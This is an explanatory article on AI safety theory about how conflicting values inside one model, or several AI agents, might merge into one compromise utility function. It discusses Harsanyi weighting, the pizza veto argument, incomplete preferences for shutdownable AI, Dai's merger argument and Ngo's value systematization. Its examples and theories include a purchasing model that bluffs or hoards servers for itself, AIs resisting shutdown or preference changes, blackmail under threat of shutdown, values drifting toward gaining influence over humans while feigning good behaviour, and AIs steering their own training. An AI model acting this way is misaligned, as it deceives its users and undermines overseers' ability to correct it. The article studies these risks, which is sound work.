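# Merging the Values of Subagents or AI Agents into One Compromise Utility Function

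## What is merged, and who the parties are

In AI safety theory, merging values means replacing several parties' separate goals with one utility function that they all then serve. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Writers discuss two cases. In one, training has left a single AI model with conflicting values, and the model settles on a compromise between them. In the other, several AI agents with different goals agree to pursue a common one. A party is any part of a model, or any whole agent, whose values enter the merger.

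Suppose a company uses a language model to buy computing capacity, and the model learned in training to value honesty, helpfulness and acquiring resources. A supplier asks whether a rival has offered a lower price, and none has. The model can admit this and pay full price for the servers the company needs, which is the most honest plan. It can bluff and get the same servers at a discount, which helps the company most. Or it can order far more servers than the company needs and keep the spare capacity for its own use. No plan is best by all three values, so the model has to decide how much each one matters.

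The case is invented, but some researchers expect AIs to have a similar mix of values. Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *Value systematization* (2023) that AIs will probably first learn values close to the strategies that earned them reward. He lists honesty and obedience, which users generally want; curiosity and gaining access to more tools, which users want only sometimes; and stockpiling resources, which users dislike but may reward by mistake. Ngo agrees that his account is speculative.

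The same conflict could arise between separate agents, each holding one of these values. One agent cares only that the supplier hears the truth, another only about what the user wants, and a third only about getting servers. They face the same question from the supplier and the same three plans, but a separate agent can own things, walk out of the talks, or misreport what it wants. A value inside one model has no assets to withdraw, and further training can strengthen or remove it during the conflict.

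### A two-party example

The numerical example below leaves out the user's agent and keeps the other two. If they fail to agree, each writes to the supplier separately, the messages contradict each other, and the sale falls through. The figures come from *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, a forum post that assigns them to three unnamed states of the world.

| Outcome | Resource agent | Honesty agent | Sum |
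|---|---|---|---|
| X: no agreement, no sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y: full disclosure, a few servers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Z: one awkward fact left out, many servers | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The numbers also determine which gambles each agent prefers. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains expected utility as the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For the resource agent, a coin toss between X and Z has an expected utility of 1.5, so it prefers the toss to getting Y for certain, which is worth 1. For the honesty agent, the toss is worth 0.5 and Y is worth 2, so it prefers Y. An agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility is an expected utility maximiser.

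Both agents prefer Y and Z to X, but switching between Y and Z helps one agent only by hurting the other. Y and Z therefore lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no party can gain without another losing. Any lottery between Y and Z is also on the frontier. For example, a fair coin toss gives the resource agent an expected utility of 2 and the honesty agent 1.5.

X is the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if there is no deal. Neither agent has a reason to accept less. Suppose the resource agent could reach a utility of 1.5 without a deal by buying some servers alone. It would then reject Y, which gives it 1, and accept only Z or a lottery with at least a one-in-four chance of Z.

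A merged utility function combines the two columns into one. It is usually a weighted sum, for reasons that trace back to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It multiplies each party's utility by a weight and adds the results. With both weights at 1, the merged function ranks Z first, as the last column shows. If the honesty agent's weight rises to 3 and the other stays at 1, Y scores 7 and Z scores 6. Y overtakes Z once the honesty agent's weight is more than twice the resource agent's. No pair of positive weights ranks X first. The weights therefore determine which point on the frontier the parties reach, and most of the bargaining is over them.

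### Utilities have no common scale

Equal weights are not a neutral choice, because the size of the numbers in a utility function is arbitrary. If we double all of the resource agent's utilities and subtract 1, X, Y and Z become −1, 1 and 5. The agent would still make the same choices, including between gambles, so both sets of numbers describe the same preferences.

The honesty agent can exploit this by reporting 0, 2000 and 1000 instead of 0, 2 and 1. The new numbers describe its preferences just as accurately, but the sums are now 2001 for Y and 1003 for Z, so the merged function ranks Y highest. Nothing in either agent's preferences makes the smaller numbers the right ones, even though the resource agent will call this cheating. Multiplying a utility function by 1,000 has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight by 1,000, so any sum contains weights, whether or not anyone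 chose them.

One repair is to rescale each utility function so that its values have a standard deviation of 1. In this example, Z then beats Y, with a total of about 3.63 to 3.25. But if we remove X, the outcome both agents like least, and rescale again, Y and Z tie. The choice between Y and Z therefore depends on whether X is on the list. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* proposes this repair and one other, and concedes that neither is satisfactory.

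The same post shows that the difficulty also arises within one mind. Suppose someone prefers C to B and B to A but is unsure by how much. They give even odds to the step from A to C being twice or ten times the step from A to B. They must choose between B for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If the scale sets A to 0 and B to 1, the lottery has the higher expected utility, 1.2 to 1. If it sets A to 0 and C to 1, B has the higher expected utility, 0.3 to 0.2, even though the person's knowledge is the same. A model weighing honesty against resources is in much the same position, since there is no given rate for converting one value into the other.

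### Subagents and shards

It is much less clear what the parties are inside a single model than when the agents are separate. Before this question arose, Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* described human intelligence as the product of simple interacting parts, each mindless by itself. Writers on AI now speak of subagents, parts of one mind that can be described as having their own goals, but they differ over how much intelligence to attribute to a part.

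Quintin Pope and Alex Turner write about "shards", most of which they compare, as optimisers, to a bacterium or a thermostat. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, describes shards as influences on decisions that reward has formed and that particular contexts activate. For example, when someone finds a friend's smile rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, and those thoughts come more readily in similar situations. When several shards are active at once, they "bid" for plans, according to a list of the theory's main theses by the forum user LawrenceC, cited in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*

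An honesty shard in the purchasing model might therefore be little more than a learned tendency to answer direct questions accurately. The padded server order might not activate it, because nobody asked about the order.

In *The coalitional frame*, Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and act to preserve themselves. He finds this plausible for subagents the size of a broad worldview, and less plausible the smaller they are. A worldview built around honesty would also have implications for the padded order, for silence, and for how the next round of training might affect the model's honesty.

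The difference matters for bargaining because a party can turn down a deal only if it can compare what it would get with and without one. A worldview-sized subagent might be able to make that comparison, but a thermostat can't. If a model's values are mostly shards, then "negotiation" is shorthand for how competing influences on its behavior add up and how training changes them. Ngo calls his own frame speculative and vague, so the claim that subagents literally negotiate needs more support than he has yet given it.

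*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and defines the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its probability. A subagent that likes cats, for example, assigns high probability to observations of petting a cat. This definition doesn't require awareness or a drive to survive, so both a shard and a worldview could qualify. Lee and colleagues say such a model should capture people's impulses to dominate alongside their wish to cooperate, as well as a tendency towards self-preservation in language models, which could show up as blackmail under threat of shutdown.

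### Trade, sum and replacement

The proposal that AIs might merge their goals dates back at least to *trade or merge?*, which Wei Dai (2008) posted to the SL4 mailing list in July 2008. Dai wrote that two AIs that want to cooperate can either trade or merge, as two corporations can, and that merging may suit AIs better than it suits companies, mainly because it would cost them less. To merge, the two AIs would build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and would give it all their information and assets.

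The parties can also remain separate. In a variant for minds that can modify themselves, each member of a group rewrites its own goals so that all of them maximise the same combined function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone has done it. Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might end up as a single agent if the parties merged outright. Rewriting goals might stop short of that, because once only two groups remained, there would be no third party to check them.

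Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, soon found a difficulty with merging. He imagined one AI that wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. An AI maximising the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the less likely goal would know this beforehand and refuse to merge.

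*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later forum post, observes that an AI designed to let humans shut it down or change it could seemingly not merge with an AI that lacks this property. The post implies that if merging gives AIs a competitive advantage, this kind of safety puts an AI at a disadvantage.

The parties to a trade keep their separate goals. The honesty agent might accept the omitted fact this time in return for full disclosure in the next ten negotiations, but it would still care only about honesty afterwards. A weighted sum combines the parties' goals into one, with a term for each party.

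Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a different process, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His example is a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty is good only for its effects, and starts lying whenever lying is useful. He suggests that AIs might similarly replace the goals of curiosity, gaining access to tools and stockpiling resources with "gaining power over the world".

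Suppose a lie that nobody will ever discover would save the user money and bring in more servers. The three arrangements treat this lie differently. If the agents only trade, the honesty agent objects, and the others have to offer it something in return for its consent or stop cooperating with it. An agent maximising a weighted sum of the values subtracts the weighted loss of honesty from the gains, and lies if the gains are larger. If a broader value has replaced honesty, the agent subtracts nothing for the dishonesty itself.

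People do confuse the last two. One commenter on Ngo's post modelled a person torn between two moral rules as maximising u1 + u2. In this model, the person hesitates, works out which rule matters more in the case at hand, and acts. Ngo replied that such people's rules are too loosely defined to be added. Many would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, would refuse to push a man in front of it, and would also deny that using a lever rather than one's hands makes a moral difference. On his view, the conflict has no definite answer until the person has systematised the rules, which may change them. The commenter answered that any rule that makes some actions likelier than others can be rewritten as a utility function, whatever the person believes about utility. That is mathematically sound for a rule with settled verdicts. Where the verdicts contradict one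 another, as they do about the trolley, someone has to decide what the rule requires before the sum can be computed.

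## Why divided minds and groups of agents would merge

A party has no reason to give up its separate goal unless it expects to do better under the merged one. The main argument for merging is that when each party can block a decision, the parties sometimes refuse trades that, taken together, would have benefited all of them. John Wentworth and David Lorell make this argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, using pizza as an example. Four years earlier, Wentworth had thought a committee of subagents could keep its vetoes without losing anything.

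### Two vetoes and one pizza

John and David share one pizza, which starts out as plain cheese. Both like cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Three times, someone offers to swap John and David's current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

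As a pair, John and David have incomplete preferences, meaning that they leave some options unranked without treating them as equally good. No utility function describes how the pair choose, because it would have to give unranked options the same utility. The pair don't rank anchovy against either mushroom or pepperoni, so all three would have the same utility, yet both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

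The waste is visible across different runs of offers. In some runs the pair refuse anchovy and end up with mushroom, and in others they refuse pepperoni and end up with anchovy. If they had accepted both times, they would have ended up with anchovy in the first case and pepperoni in the second. Over the two runs they would have had just as much anchovy, but more pepperoni and less mushroom, which both of them want.

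So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract. John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now rank all five toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Adding their utilities gives the same order.

If pepperoni offers are common and anchovy offers are rare, this is a bad deal for David, because he will often lose an anchovy pizza and seldom gain one. Wentworth and Lorell therefore make the contract random. A lottery at the signing decides whether each man gives up his veto, with the odds set so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same.

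Suppose each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The table gives the chances, out of 64, of ending up with each pizza.

| | Vetoes kept | Both vetoes dropped | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| David's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| John's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |

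With these offers, dropping both vetoes with certainty helps both men, but David barely gains. Under the randomised contract, John drops his veto with certainty and David drops his with a probability of two-thirds. The only effect is to shift a probability of 3/64 from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each man's expected utility by 3/64. If David keeps his veto after the lottery, anchovy and pepperoni stay unranked relative to each other, but both now rank above mushroom and below sausage, so a utility function can treat them as tied.

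### The general claim and its assumptions

Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete when it prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. They argue that any such system can do better by adding the missing preferences at random. In the pizza case, John and David end up with anchovy more often as John becomes more likely to drop his veto, and less often as David becomes more likely to drop his. Both effects are continuous, so they cancel at some pair of probabilities, and the only remaining change is a shift from mushroom to pepperoni.

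If a system's preferences are not strongly incomplete, its unranked options fall into sets of ties. Ranking these sets and numbering them in order gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the parties have a reason to keep signing contracts until a utility function describes the group's preferences. When those preferences have many gaps at once, the parties still have to bargain over how to fill them.

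The argument relies on several assumptions, most of them acknowledged in the original text. One is that John and David expect the same offers. If David expects far more pepperoni offers than John does, there may be no odds that both would accept, though side bets could perhaps fix this.

The parties are also oddly short-sighted during trading. They plan ahead when they sign the contract, but then never accept a worse pizza to swap it for a better one later. Wentworth and Lorell think this fits cases where a designer, or a process such as evolution or training, sets an agent's preferences beforehand. If the parties do look ahead while trading, the argument has to account for how later swaps affect each pizza's value. A mushroom pizza that someone hopes to exchange for sausage loses value as the offers run out, so the contract would have to be a policy that changes over time rather than a fixed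 ranking.

The contract also has to be binding. With the offers assumed above, if John drops his veto and David keeps his, John loses 5/64 and David gains 7/64. Each man does best by keeping his own veto whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Verifying and enforcing such a deal between AIs is a separate problem.

Arranging a contract may take more resources than it brings in, and when the parties have private information, even rational traders sometimes miss deals that would benefit both. The gain also depends on the right offers being made. Suppose, for example, that John and David would each refuse to die so that the other could live. If John died for David, no later trade could make up for it, because none could bring John back.

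### Avoiding the waste without filling the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell wrote up the argument after the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build AIs that people can switch off. Such an AI would have no preference between futures where someone presses its shutdown button and futures where nobody does, so it would have no reason to spend resources influencing which happens. This proposal may not work if capable AIs tend to complete their preferences.

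Thornley had already disputed the theory behind that worry. People often cite "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy, a plan that leaves it worse off, by its own preferences, than another available plan would. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he found that none of the theorems has this conclusion. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. The theorem therefore does not show what an agent loses by having incomplete preferences.

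Replying to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley agreed that their veto rule leads to dominated strategies, but pointed out that it is only one possible rule. He proposed another, which he called Caprice. Under this rule, an agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all of its utility functions and better according to at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

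Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza, and the only way to get pepperoni is to accept anchovy first. Under the veto rule, it refuses the anchovy and keeps the mushroom. Caprice rules out keeping the mushroom because pepperoni is better by both utility functions, so the agent takes the anchovy and then either keeps it or trades it for pepperoni. Either way, the agent avoids the dominated strategy without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

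Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades will be available. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance that pepperoni will be available later, accepting anchovy now is a gamble between anchovy and pepperoni, which the agent can compare with mushroom. If it prefers the gamble, it accepts the anchovy. If it has no preference between the gamble and mushroom, keeping the mushroom is not a mistake by its own standards.

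That answer depends on which gambles an agent may reasonably leave unranked. The philosophy article *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the principle that you must prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you like better. The principle doesn't rank Thornley's gamble against mushroom, because anchovy is no improvement on mushroom for the agent as a whole. But it seems to rank the randomised contract above the vetoes, since the contract only replaces some chances of mushroom with equal chances of pepperoni. If these inferences from the principle are right, an agent with incomplete preferences should prefer the contract's odds, but it could get them by adopting a plan for these three offers, without permanently ranking the toppings.

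Sami Petersen formalized a rule of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans, keeps those that are acceptable now, and chooses any of these that wasn't strictly worse than another of them at an earlier stage. He proved that an agent following the rule is never forced into a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. This also holds under uncertainty if the agent works backwards from its possible later choices. An agent that instead replans at every step gets the same guarantee if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

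Petersen also asked whether such an agent would gradually complete its preferences by making choices. He compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but it still picked the direction arbitrarily. He proved two results for an agent that doesn't know what choices lie ahead. If no new options appear, none of the gaps in its preferences close. If new options appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how complete its preferences can become, and some gaps always remain.

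Wentworth objected that the rule simply moves all the completion to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. An AI that picked a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button would then stop people from pressing it. Petersen replied that the gap is still there after the choice. A small improvement to one of two options would make an indifferent agent choose that option every time, but this doesn't happen when there is a gap. He agreed that a gap alone would not make an AI safe to shut down, and said Thornley's proposal has further requirements for that.

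### What survives of the argument

Thornley and Petersen show that a single agent can avoid waste without completing its preferences, which refutes the claim that only utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies. Their rules do much less for a committee. Under Caprice, the agent that accepts anchovy on the way to pepperoni may stop at anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom they started with. That is no loss to a single agent with no preference between the two toppings, but John would veto the plan unless David promised to go on to pepperoni. So parties with their own interests still need an agreement. In his exchange with Wentworth, Petersen said his results do not rely on subagents, and that collusion between subagents looked like the main initial hurdle to building an agent with stable preference gaps out of them.

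The agreement could be quite narrow, though. A promise about one sequence of trades would be enough to recover the pepperoni. The parties would reach a single utility function covering every choice only if they kept meeting new conflicts and could write a contract for each with little effort.

Training could also complete a model's preferences without any bargaining. Thornley accepted that a far-sighted process shaping a short-sighted agent might do better by filling the gaps in its preferences, though he was unsure whether ordinary training would do this. Human designers could choose to keep the gaps, he added, but the agent might not help preserve them. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist being changed to choose Y. It has no such reason to protect a gap, because filling one never leads it to a choice it now considers worse. Thornley called this a serious limitation that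 he did not yet know how to overcome.

### Dogs and diamonds

In Alex Turner's theory, shards are learned, context-dependent motives. Wei Dai asked Turner whether a mind made of shards would eventually become something like an expected utility maximiser, either because the shards agreed on a compromise utility function or because one coalition took control. Turner thought many such minds would become expected utility maximisers, but considered this a mild claim.

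Turner's example is a mind that cares about both dogs and diamonds. In some situations the dog shard interferes with the diamond shard, such as by making the mind daydream about dogs when it should be working. The mind then does worse overall, and ends up with fewer diamonds and less time or money for looking after dogs. This is a dominated strategy by the standards of both shards. Turner argued that, given enough time and the ability to modify itself, the mind would move towards a procedure that stops its shards from interfering with each other.

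Turner expected the existing shards to judge any utility function before adopting it. If they foresaw that a function would lead to a universe filled half with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like ones, they would reject it, because neither shard wants that. He saw a utility function as a rule of thumb for making good decisions in the situations the mind expects to meet, and thought that working out what to do in bizarre situations would waste computing power.

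Dai asked why the procedure would not be explicit expected utility maximisation, with a utility function that fully represents both values. This seemed to him the surest way to keep the shards from ever obstructing each other again, even in unforeseen situations. It would also let the mind merge more easily with similar agents later. He acknowledged that there could be obstacles, but called explicit utility maximisation the best guess about what advanced AI will look like.

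The mind could solve the daydreaming problem with a schedule, working on diamonds during the day and leaving dogs for the evening, without deciding how many diamonds a dog is worth. Such a schedule can still waste opportunities, as when a rare diamond turns up in the evening, and the general argument for a weighted sum relies on that kind of loss. But if the shards adopt a function that settles unforeseen cases in advance, they agree to tradeoffs they cannot yet see. Dai himself worried that shards, which need not be very smart, might pick a bad function by mistake, or one that suits the AI but harms people. He also worried that competition might force shard-based AIs to become optimisers before they were ready.

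Small shards also can't foresee a universe full of squiggles by themselves, so Turner's safeguard works only if the mind as a whole can predict the results and its shards respond to the prediction.

### Trading costs and merging costs

Dai's original argument for merging separate agents was about costs. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run or work for a company don't fully share its goals. A company keeps paying agency costs for as long as it exists.

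Two AIs that trade with each other face the same costs as two companies that do. But if they merge into a new AI, they only need to check once, during construction, that it will pursue their combined goals. Dai argued that there are no agency costs after that, because the new AI has no private goals. He also thought it would be easier to check an AI while building it than to find out what code an existing AI is running.

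This is why he thought a whole society of AIs might become a single agent. The comparison with companies isn't enough to support the step from two AIs to a whole society. Each further merger has to leave everyone who joins better off, and an AI that expects the others to merge anyway could hold out for better terms. AIs that merge also still have to bargain. They must settle the weights once, for all future decisions, so a mistake would do far more harm than one in a trade agreement that the partners can revise the next year.

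*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* repeats the prediction and argues that if AIs can keep the peace by combining their utility functions, they don't need laws for that purpose, so efforts to preserve today's legal institutions for them would probably be futile. This challenges a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson, who compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. He argued that people should care mostly about whether the robots respect property rights, and would be safest if the robots used the same laws among themselves.

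One forum critic rejects the idea that AIs will merge once they are smart enough. The critic argues that current AIs cannot merge with one another, and that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree and will probably grow gradually. Humans would then hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do. If power became concentrated as AIs got better at coordinating, people could notice and pull back before the harm became extreme. Agents with different values and different amounts of power would still have good reasons to use law and trade, since even the powerful usually lose less this way than by fighting.

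Another participant replied that gradual progress doesn't stop sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as one agent. That is true, but the critic's argument is mainly about timing, which matters a great deal for whether humans can respond. Dai's comparison also applies only once AIs have goals they can write into a successor and can inspect the result. Until then, merging has drawbacks that his comparison leaves out. The critic's optimism is weak too, because it requires people to recognise growing coordination among AIs as dangerous while it is still making those AIs more useful.

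### Would a written compromise prevent goal drift?

A group of AIs might also merge to protect its members' goals from drifting over time. None of these writers argues that committing to a written compromise would help a group in this way. Dai's reason for merging is to gain from cooperation, and Wentworth and Lorell's is to avoid wasted trades. The closest argument is about a single AI that values diamonds. It rejects a plan that it foresees would make it care less about diamonds, because it predicts that the plan would lead to fewer diamonds.

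We can extend this to a group, though only by inference. Suppose two AIs cooperate without a written agreement, and each expects that further training may change the other's goals so that it no longer wants what they agreed to pursue. If they write down a utility function now and build an agent that keeps to it, each secures a share for its present goals. This protection fails if the agent's own motives drift away from the written function. The parties would also lose the chance to correct a bad compromise. An AI that expects its bargaining position to improve might do better to wait, even at some risk to its goals.

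## Value systematization as bargaining inside one model

The parts of a single model may reach a compromise gradually, without an explicit agreement, as the model learns to treat its old values as special cases of something broader. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes two pressures on this process: simplicity, which favors a few broad values over many narrow ones, and what he calls conservatism, which favors keeping the values and goals the agent already has.

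Ngo borrows the idea from science, where physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists have to balance a new theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. An agent revising its values has no data to fit, so it balances simplicity against fit with its existing values. Utilitarianism is his clearest human example. It replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for welfare but contradicts many of them, so it mostly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about keeping those intuitions. Someone who extends their concern from friends to strangers gives up much less.

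Some of the changes Ngo imagines for AIs look benign. An AI that values human morality and coordinating with other AIs might come to value "benevolence towards other agents". In a more dangerous change, an AI that values emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, comes to value "gaining influence over humans". Ngo expects the AI to behave acceptably before such a change, because any extreme act would violate many of its values at once. Afterwards it might keep behaving well for a while, but only as a way to gain influence. The change might not happen until the AI meets a new situation, much as a politician might think seriously about what to do with power only after winning it.

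Both pressures, conservatism and simplicity, have plausible sources in training. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps, so what the network already represents changes slowly. Developers may also avoid large shifts because they make a model less reliable. Simplicity is favored because trained networks tend towards simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency by penalising large weights. If developers also reward an AI for explaining its intentions before it acts, it may learn to favor intentions that are quick to explain. Nobody has a good measure of either pressure. Ngo points out that counting changes in the weights would not work for conservatism, because a model could keep most of its goals while reversing which goals serve which others.

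He expects early AGIs to be more conservative than people, because brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simple values more. Simplicity can also make values narrower. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and its developers then train it in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward, and if that value is simpler to represent, it may replace the broader one.

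### The coalitional frame

In this first account, systematization comes mostly from training. Ngo's later post *Coalitional agency*, which sets out the coalitional frame, gives the goals themselves an active role. It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that many kinds of agent would protect their current goals. Ngo objects to complete protection because concepts change. A medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven might learn that there are no souls and no heaven. If the goal were fixed, they would have to base every decision on increasingly convoluted scenarios in which God exists after all. It would be more sensible to drop the goal or adapt it, for example into avoiding torture while alive. An agent therefore needs some mixture of conservatism and systematization, and Ngo treats the mixture as the result of a bargain.

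His first premise is that goals act as subagents aware of their situation. He raises the objection that people still dispute whether whole AIs understand their situation, so the claim is even more speculative for their parts. He answers that we can hardly describe a person's inner conflicts without attributing some awareness to the parts, and that patterns found in one kind of agent often recur in others. The usefulness of this description for people is weaker evidence than finding such parts in a neural network would be.

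Even in people, a value may be too spread out to act as a party to a bargain. tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that one human value is not a single piece of brain, a single concept or a single plan. Someone who sees an old friend may feel a brief warmth that fades without reviving the habits they shared. Both the warmth and the habits were part of valuing the friendship, so it is hard to say which would do the bargaining. tsvibt allows that a mind with a cleaner design might be different.

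Ngo's second premise is that the wish to systematize bargains with the agent's other goals, and that the outcome shapes how those goals develop. An obvious objection is that gradient descent will change AIs without their consent. Ngo replies that in the long term AIs may gain some control over their training. They could select or create the data they learn from, influence their updates through what they explore or think about, or persuade people to change the training. But these are things a whole AI could do. The premise also requires that one goal within the AI be able to use them to resist another, and Ngo doesn't explain how.

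The third premise is that outside incentives affect the bargaining positions of the agent's goals, and how easily those goals can make binding agreements, but do not dominate the agent's behavior. Ngo asks what would make an agreement binding without outside enforcement. A later version of the agent might be under great pressure to break an earlier version's promises, especially if the earlier version was badly mistaken and the promises are burdensome to keep. The earlier version would usually not be intelligent enough to predict whether its successor would keep them, so it couldn't make its promises depend on that prediction.

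Ngo's tentative answer appeals to symmetry. If an agent breaks the promises of its past self, it has little reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. Many agents might therefore settle on keeping past promises, and a smarter agent with more resources can often satisfy its earlier wishes with little effort. Ngo says a main goal of his research is to find out whether agents would really settle on this.

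He doesn't defend the claim that outside incentives don't dominate. They plausibly do dominate during ordinary training, because developers decide what to reward and the updates can weaken any goal that gets in the way. The claim is more plausible for an AI that has some control over its own updates.

If the bargaining frame is right, an AI's final values depend heavily on which goals had power early on. Ngo contrasts this with the "squiggle-maximizer", a hypothetical AI that systematizes its values until it cares only about producing a tiny molecular pattern. In his frame, this happens only when the wish to systematize has enough bargaining power to override every other goal.

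### Why replace X, Y and Z with W?

The commenter who modelled moral rules as a sum of utilities had a more basic objection to *Value systematization*. They asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would start caring about a simpler value, W, instead, just because it discovered that W summarises all three. The agent might use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it would keep checking that W still served X, Y and Z.

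For example, suppose the purchasing model values giving truthful answers, keeping promises and admitting mistakes. In training, all three made people trust it, so "people trust me" summarizes them neatly. The summary fails when the model can tell a lie that nobody will discover. A model that still cares about truthful answers has a reason not to tell the lie, and for the same reason it shouldn't want to become a model that cares only about trust.

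The commenter explained human systematization as a kind of forgetting. An agent that cares only about Alice and Bob, but plans on the scale of whole countries, may find it convenient to aim for a stronger economy. An ideal agent would remember that it was doing this for Alice and Bob, but people who think about the large scale for long enough start to care about the economy, or humanity, for its own sake.

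Ngo replied that this takes X, Y and Z to be clearer than they usually are. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suited their environments, mixed up with their religious beliefs. Darwin's theory showed that this idea had never been fully specified, rather than leaving it intact and adding another. Values can also be underspecified, even before they conflict. For example, the purchasing model's value of honesty may not determine whether leaving out one awkward fact counts as lying. The model can keep its old values and put up with the gaps, or adopt a simpler value that fills them and accept that the old ones may change a great deal. Ngo thinks highly capable minds will tend to find and correct the parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

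The commenter then gave the example of someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute, and said that learning how the rest of the machine works would give that person no reason to want anything else. Ngo answered that if the gear constantly repairs itself with new material, it may become unclear what counts as the same gear, and "the gear that moves the piston" might then be a much simpler thing to care about. The commenter called this finding out what you valued all along, rather than changing your values.

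Other participants doubted that gaps in a value need a general solution. One asked why an agent shouldn't follow whichever intuition feels stronger at the time, as people often do. Another suggested adding an exception that gives one rule priority in this kind of situation, and compared this to how chess players refine their principles as they improve.

The objection succeeds for an agent whose values are definite and whose picture of the world is accurate. Values learned from feedback are unlikely to be that definite, so Ngo is right that an agent with such values will often need some way to settle new cases. But it doesn't necessarily need W, because a list of exceptions or a weighted sum could settle the same cases while keeping X, Y and Z. To prefer W, the agent must also care about simplicity. Ngo includes this condition in the final statement of his view, which is that agents will systematize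 insofar as they value simplicity, or insofar as they have incomplete concepts and want well-defined preferences across many situations.

The commenter had said from the start that systematization would require a drive towards it strong enough to overpower whole coalitions of other values. The coalitional frame includes this required drive as one of the bargaining parties. The drive's strength in an AI is an empirical question, and neither side had a measurement. The commenter doubted that the drive is especially strong even in people, and noted that the simplest possible values would be no values at all.

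The objection also assumes that the agent chooses whether to replace its values. If gradient descent replaces X, Y and Z with W, the change doesn't depend on the model having a reason to make it. The commenter dismissed such explanations because the human examples come from conscious moral philosophy rather than a process like gradient descent. That difference makes the human examples poor evidence about training, but it doesn't show that training can't replace values in this way.

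### Bargaining power without an army

A value inside a model has no assets to withhold, so its only bargaining power is its influence on what the model does, thinks and learns. That influence can be enough to give it an advantage.

A value can gain influence by being active often when the model earns reward. Turner, writing as turntrout, made up a detailed training story in which researchers want an AI to value diamonds. They reward it for approaching diamonds, then put a diamond at the end of every task, from chess games to mazes. The diamond shard contributes to success in all the tasks, so training strengthens it more than any other. A shard for human approval also forms, but it stays weak because approval seldom leads to reward. Power-seeking becomes a strong motive of its own because it helps with many tasks.

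Later the AI notices that its shards sometimes work against each other, and it adopts a single utility function. Turner calls this a values handshake, a term for deals in which rival AIs merge their goals or divide resources according to their strength. In his version the parties are the shards active in the AI at that moment, so a dormant shard has no influence on the new utility function, however much it influences the AI in other situations.

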